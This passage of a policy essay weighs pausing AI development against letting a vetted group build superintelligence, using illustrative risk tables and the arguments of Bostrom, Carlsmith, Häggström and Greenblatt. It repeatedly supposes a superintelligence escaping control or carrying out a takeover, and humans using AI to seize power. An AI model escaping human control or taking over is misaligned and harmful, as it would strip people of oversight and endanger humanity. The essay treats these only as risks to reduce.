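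Another commenter objects that the same reasoning would have led every earlier generation to gamble humanity's future on any slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replies that he doesn't endorse this perspective as the whole truth, only as a possible component of a more plausible view. He also notes that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it means nobody should base policy on the result without adding the other components.

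In the model, a 20% chance that everyone dies also counts the same as the certain death of a random fifth of humanity. Hardly anyone would kill a fifth of the world to lengthen the lives of the rest. Yet for anyone who cares about future generations, the gamble is worse than those certain deaths, because there might be no future generations. When a reader raised this, Bostrom answered that killing people may differ morally from allowing a technology to advance, and that his simplest model shows only the effect on life expectancy, not what is acceptable.

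In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström doubts that people have the preferences assumed in the model. He expects that the average person, offered a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, would think the question absurd. He considers it unacceptably paternalistic to dismiss this reaction as confusion about their own interests when there is a high chance of killing them.

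Other readers complained that Bostrom gives no probability that medicine will greatly extend life without superintelligence. He does test a sudden drop in the ordinary death rate, which lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3 in a scenario with a starting risk of 50% and a capable system five years away. He agrees that progress on ageing would be a good reason to wait longer. But he doesn't estimate how likely that progress is, so his main results probably favour launching too early.

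### Carlsmith's break-even rate

Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5% is too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75%. Bostrom's figure spreads deaths evenly over the roughly 40 years that people alive today have left on average, but most of them will die towards the end of that period. Far fewer people would therefore die during a delay of a few years than a constant 2.5% implies.

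With the corrected figure of 0.75% in Bostrom's formula, the wait in the example increases from 8 months to 11 years. That is somewhat too long, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, but there is no longer a case for launching within months.

Carlsmith uses a simpler test, in which delay is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk from AI faster than other dangers build up for people or civilisation. For individuals, the other danger is the 0.75% yearly chance of dying. For civilisation, he uses a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which comes to about 10% over a century. Even if superintelligence would remove both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

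A 20% risk that falls by a tenth a year drops by two points in the first year, well above that range. It would keep falling by at least 0.75 points a year for about ten years, and by at least 0.1 points a year for nearly thirty. Carlsmith expects progress to meet the threshold for some years, though maybe not for decades. The threshold is much harder to meet if the risk is already low. If AI carried only a 1% risk, a year of the same progress would cut it by just 0.1 points, so he criticises people who would pause for a risk that small without asking how fast it is falling.

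Delay could be less valuable than this for two reasons. Other dangers may grow during a pause, especially if existing AI makes biological weapons easier to build. Developers may also come out of the pause with an overhang of computing power. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that pauses and then resumes the same path it would have followed without the pause, but notes that this assumption fails if compute grows in the meantime. In the same model, a pause is worth more when the laboratory devotes a larger share of its computing to safety while it waits. A four-year pause with hardly any safety research would achieve very little.

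### An illustrative comparison

Carlsmith's test assumes that a pause holds. To compare a real pause with letting a vetted group build superintelligence, we have to include the chance that the pause fails. The figures below are illustrative, not forecasts.

| Outcome | Misalignment catastrophe | Power seizure, if no misalignment | Other existential risks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted group builds now | 20% | 10% | not counted | 28% |
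| Four-year pause holds, then someone builds | 12% | 7% | 0.4% | 18.5% |
| Pause breaks and a careless builder is first | 40% | 10% | not counted | 46% |

In the first row, misalignment causes a catastrophe 20% of the time. In the other 80% of cases, there is a 10% chance that somebody uses the AI to seize power, which adds 8 percentage points and brings the total to 28%. The pause reduces the misalignment risk by two points a year, about the same rate as in Bostrom's example. It also gives legislatures and courts time to prepare, so the seizure risk falls to 7%. Four years is roughly how long an outsider with 1% of the leader's compute would take to catch up, based on the earlier calculation.

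A pause that holds is 9.5 points better than letting the group build, and one that breaks is 18 points worse. Pausing is therefore the better choice if the chance of the pause breaking is below about 35%.

The two options are therefore nearly tied on these inputs. A pause with a 10% chance of breaking down each year has a 34% chance of breaking down within four years. If the annual chance is 5%, the four-year chance is 19% and pausing is clearly better. If the annual chance is 20%, the four-year chance is 59% and the group should build.

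The tie disappears if the group is less trustworthy. With a 25% chance of a power seizure instead of 10%, the total risk from the group rises to 40%. A broken pause is then only 6 percentage points riskier than the group, and a pause that holds is more than 21 points safer. The pause is therefore the better option unless its chance of breaking is above about 78%.

### Which inputs decide the result

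The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others unchanged. Pausing is the better choice if the chance of the pause breaking is below the threshold shown, which is 35% with the original inputs.

| Input and starting value | With a lower value | With a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Group's misalignment risk, 20% | 2% (if the risk is 10%) | 67% (if 30%) |
| Group's seizure risk, 10% | 20% (if 5%) | 78% (if 25%) |
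| Misalignment risk after a pause that holds, 12% | 46% (if 6%) | 18% (if 18%) |
| Seizure risk after a pause that holds, 7% | 42% (if 3%) | 12% (if 15%) |
| Careless builder's misalignment risk, 40% | 68% (if 25%) | 21% (if 60%) |
| Other existential risks during the pause, 0.4% | 35% (if zero) | 27% (if 4%) |

The group's own two risks matter most. If careful builders could halve their misalignment risk to 10%, they would be almost as safe as a successful pause, so pausing would be better only if the pause were very unlikely to break. The careless builder's risk matters nearly as much. In this comparison, a higher risk from carelessness favours the vetted group, because the careless builder would build first if a pause broke. People who think carelessness is very dangerous often take that as a reason to pause instead.

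Other existential risks matter very little, even at ten times Carlsmith's rate. Ordinary deaths can matter more, depending on whose interests count. At Carlsmith's rate, about 3% of people would die during a four-year pause. If each of those deaths counts as a full loss, because the person missed what superintelligence could have offered, the threshold falls from 35% to 28%, or to 9% with Bostrom's death rate. The dispute about death rates is therefore important to someone who counts only people alive today, but nearly irrelevant to someone mainly concerned with humanity's survival.

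The calculation so far is biased against the pause because it allows for the pause breaking but assumes the group always wins its race. If there is a 25% chance that a careless rival overtakes the group, the risk of choosing the group rises from 28% to 32.5%, and the pause is then the better choice as long as its chance of breaking is below 51%. Present leads are so short that a 25% chance of being overtaken seems, if anything, low.

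Published estimates vary enough to allow almost any of these results. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under the best-supported of his plans and 75% where hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. Using 7% for misalignment after a successful pause and 75% for the careless builder gives a threshold of 22%. These figures increase the harm from a broken pause more than they increase the benefit of a successful one.

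### An optimist and a pessimist about alignment

An optimist might think current methods will mostly work and four more years would improve them only slightly. A pessimist might think a superintelligence built soon would probably escape control, whoever built it, and four more years would help but not nearly enough. The table assigns plausible misalignment risks to each view and leaves the other inputs unchanged.

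| | Optimist | Starting case | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's misalignment risk | 4% | 20% | 70% |
| Misalignment risk after a pause that holds | 3% | 12% | 60% |
| Careless builder's misalignment risk | 10% | 40% | 75% |
| Total risk if the group builds | 14% | 28% | 73% |
| Total risk if the pause holds | 10% | 18.5% | 63% |
| Total risk if the pause breaks | 19% | 46% | 78% |
| Pause wins if its chance of breaking is below | 39% | 35% | 69% |

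Surprisingly, optimism about alignment doesn't settle the choice in favor of building. Nearly all of the pause's advantage in the optimist's column comes from the fall in seizure risk from 10% to 7%. If the optimist expects no political improvement over the four years, the threshold drops to about 9%, and building first is usually the better choice. So if alignment looks easy, the decision depends almost entirely on whether waiting would reduce the seizure risk.

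The pessimist should favour a pause even if it is more likely to break than to hold, because the careful group is only slightly safer than the careless builder, so it matters little if the careless builder goes first. But the pessimist still faces a 63% risk after a successful four-year pause, and will want a longer one. Suppose that twenty years would reduce the misalignment risk to 30%, with a 2% risk from other existential threats in the meantime. The threshold for the chance of breaking then rises to 89%. At a 10% yearly chance of breaking, a twenty-year pause breaks 88% of the time, so the pessimist should only slightly prefer it to building first. This somewhat understates the pause's value, since one that broke in its fifteenth year would still have allowed fifteen years of research. Making a pause more durable is therefore worth much more to a pessimist than extending its planned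 length.

### What the calculation leaves out

These totals count a power seizure as just as bad as extinction. Many people would disagree, since a dictatorship might be mild or might eventually fall. Counting a seizure as half as bad lowers the starting threshold only from 35% to 31%, but the result for the less trustworthy group from 78% to 53%. Someone who distrusts the group mainly because of its power therefore has to decide how bad its rule would be.

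The totals also leave out consent, and Häggström criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about it. Häggström accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks anyone who builds superintelligence should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A group that reduced the risk from 28% to 15% would still be imposing that 15% on billions of people who had never agreed to it. A pause would also harm people without their consent, particularly those dying of something a superintelligence might cure. But most people could still be asked for their consent after a pause, and they couldn't be after a catastrophe.

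Waiting would harm some people more than others. Roughly one in five 80-year-olds in rich countries would die during a four-year pause, compared with about one in 400 people aged 20. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst-off therefore shortens the best delay. His argument assumes that these groups would get the benefits, and a commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asks what would happen if only billionaires got the long lives. The poor would then share the risk of extinction without the benefits, and giving them extra weight would favour waiting.

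Errors in the inputs are probably correlated, which is easy to miss when they are treated as separate numbers. If alignment is harder than expected, it is harder for the vetted group, for whoever builds after the pause and for the careless builder. Someone who thinks the optimist and the pessimist are equally likely to be right should average each option's total risk across their two columns, then compare the options. This gives a threshold of 58%, which is closer to the pessimist's figure because more is at stake if the pessimist is right. The chance of a pause breaking is also linked to the risk after it breaks, because fast algorithmic progress would both break a pause sooner and leave the careless builder less time for safety work. The risk after a break may therefore be higher than a separate estimate would suggest.

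The largest omission is that people can still build a superintelligence after a pause, but can't go back once they have built one. A pause gives them time to find out whether the optimist or the pessimist is right. Bostrom models a version of this, in which developers run safety tests and decide after each one whether to launch. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. He acknowledges that the benefit depends on developers being willing to act on a bad result.

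A group that stops for four years may also lose the chance to build later, if its lead and its best researchers are gone by then. Governments could keep a vetted group on standby in case the pause broke. If that group then beat the careless builder half the time, the risk after a break would fall from 46% to 37%, and pausing would be the better choice as long as the chance of a break was below 51%. If the group always won, pausing first would be at least as good as building now, however likely the pause was to break.

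Rivals might see a standby group as preparation for cheating, though, and in a stag hunt that suspicion could restart the race. On the starting figures, if a pause without a standby group had a 30% chance of breaking, adding a group that would win the restarted race half the time would be worthwhile only if the chance of breaking stayed below about 45%.
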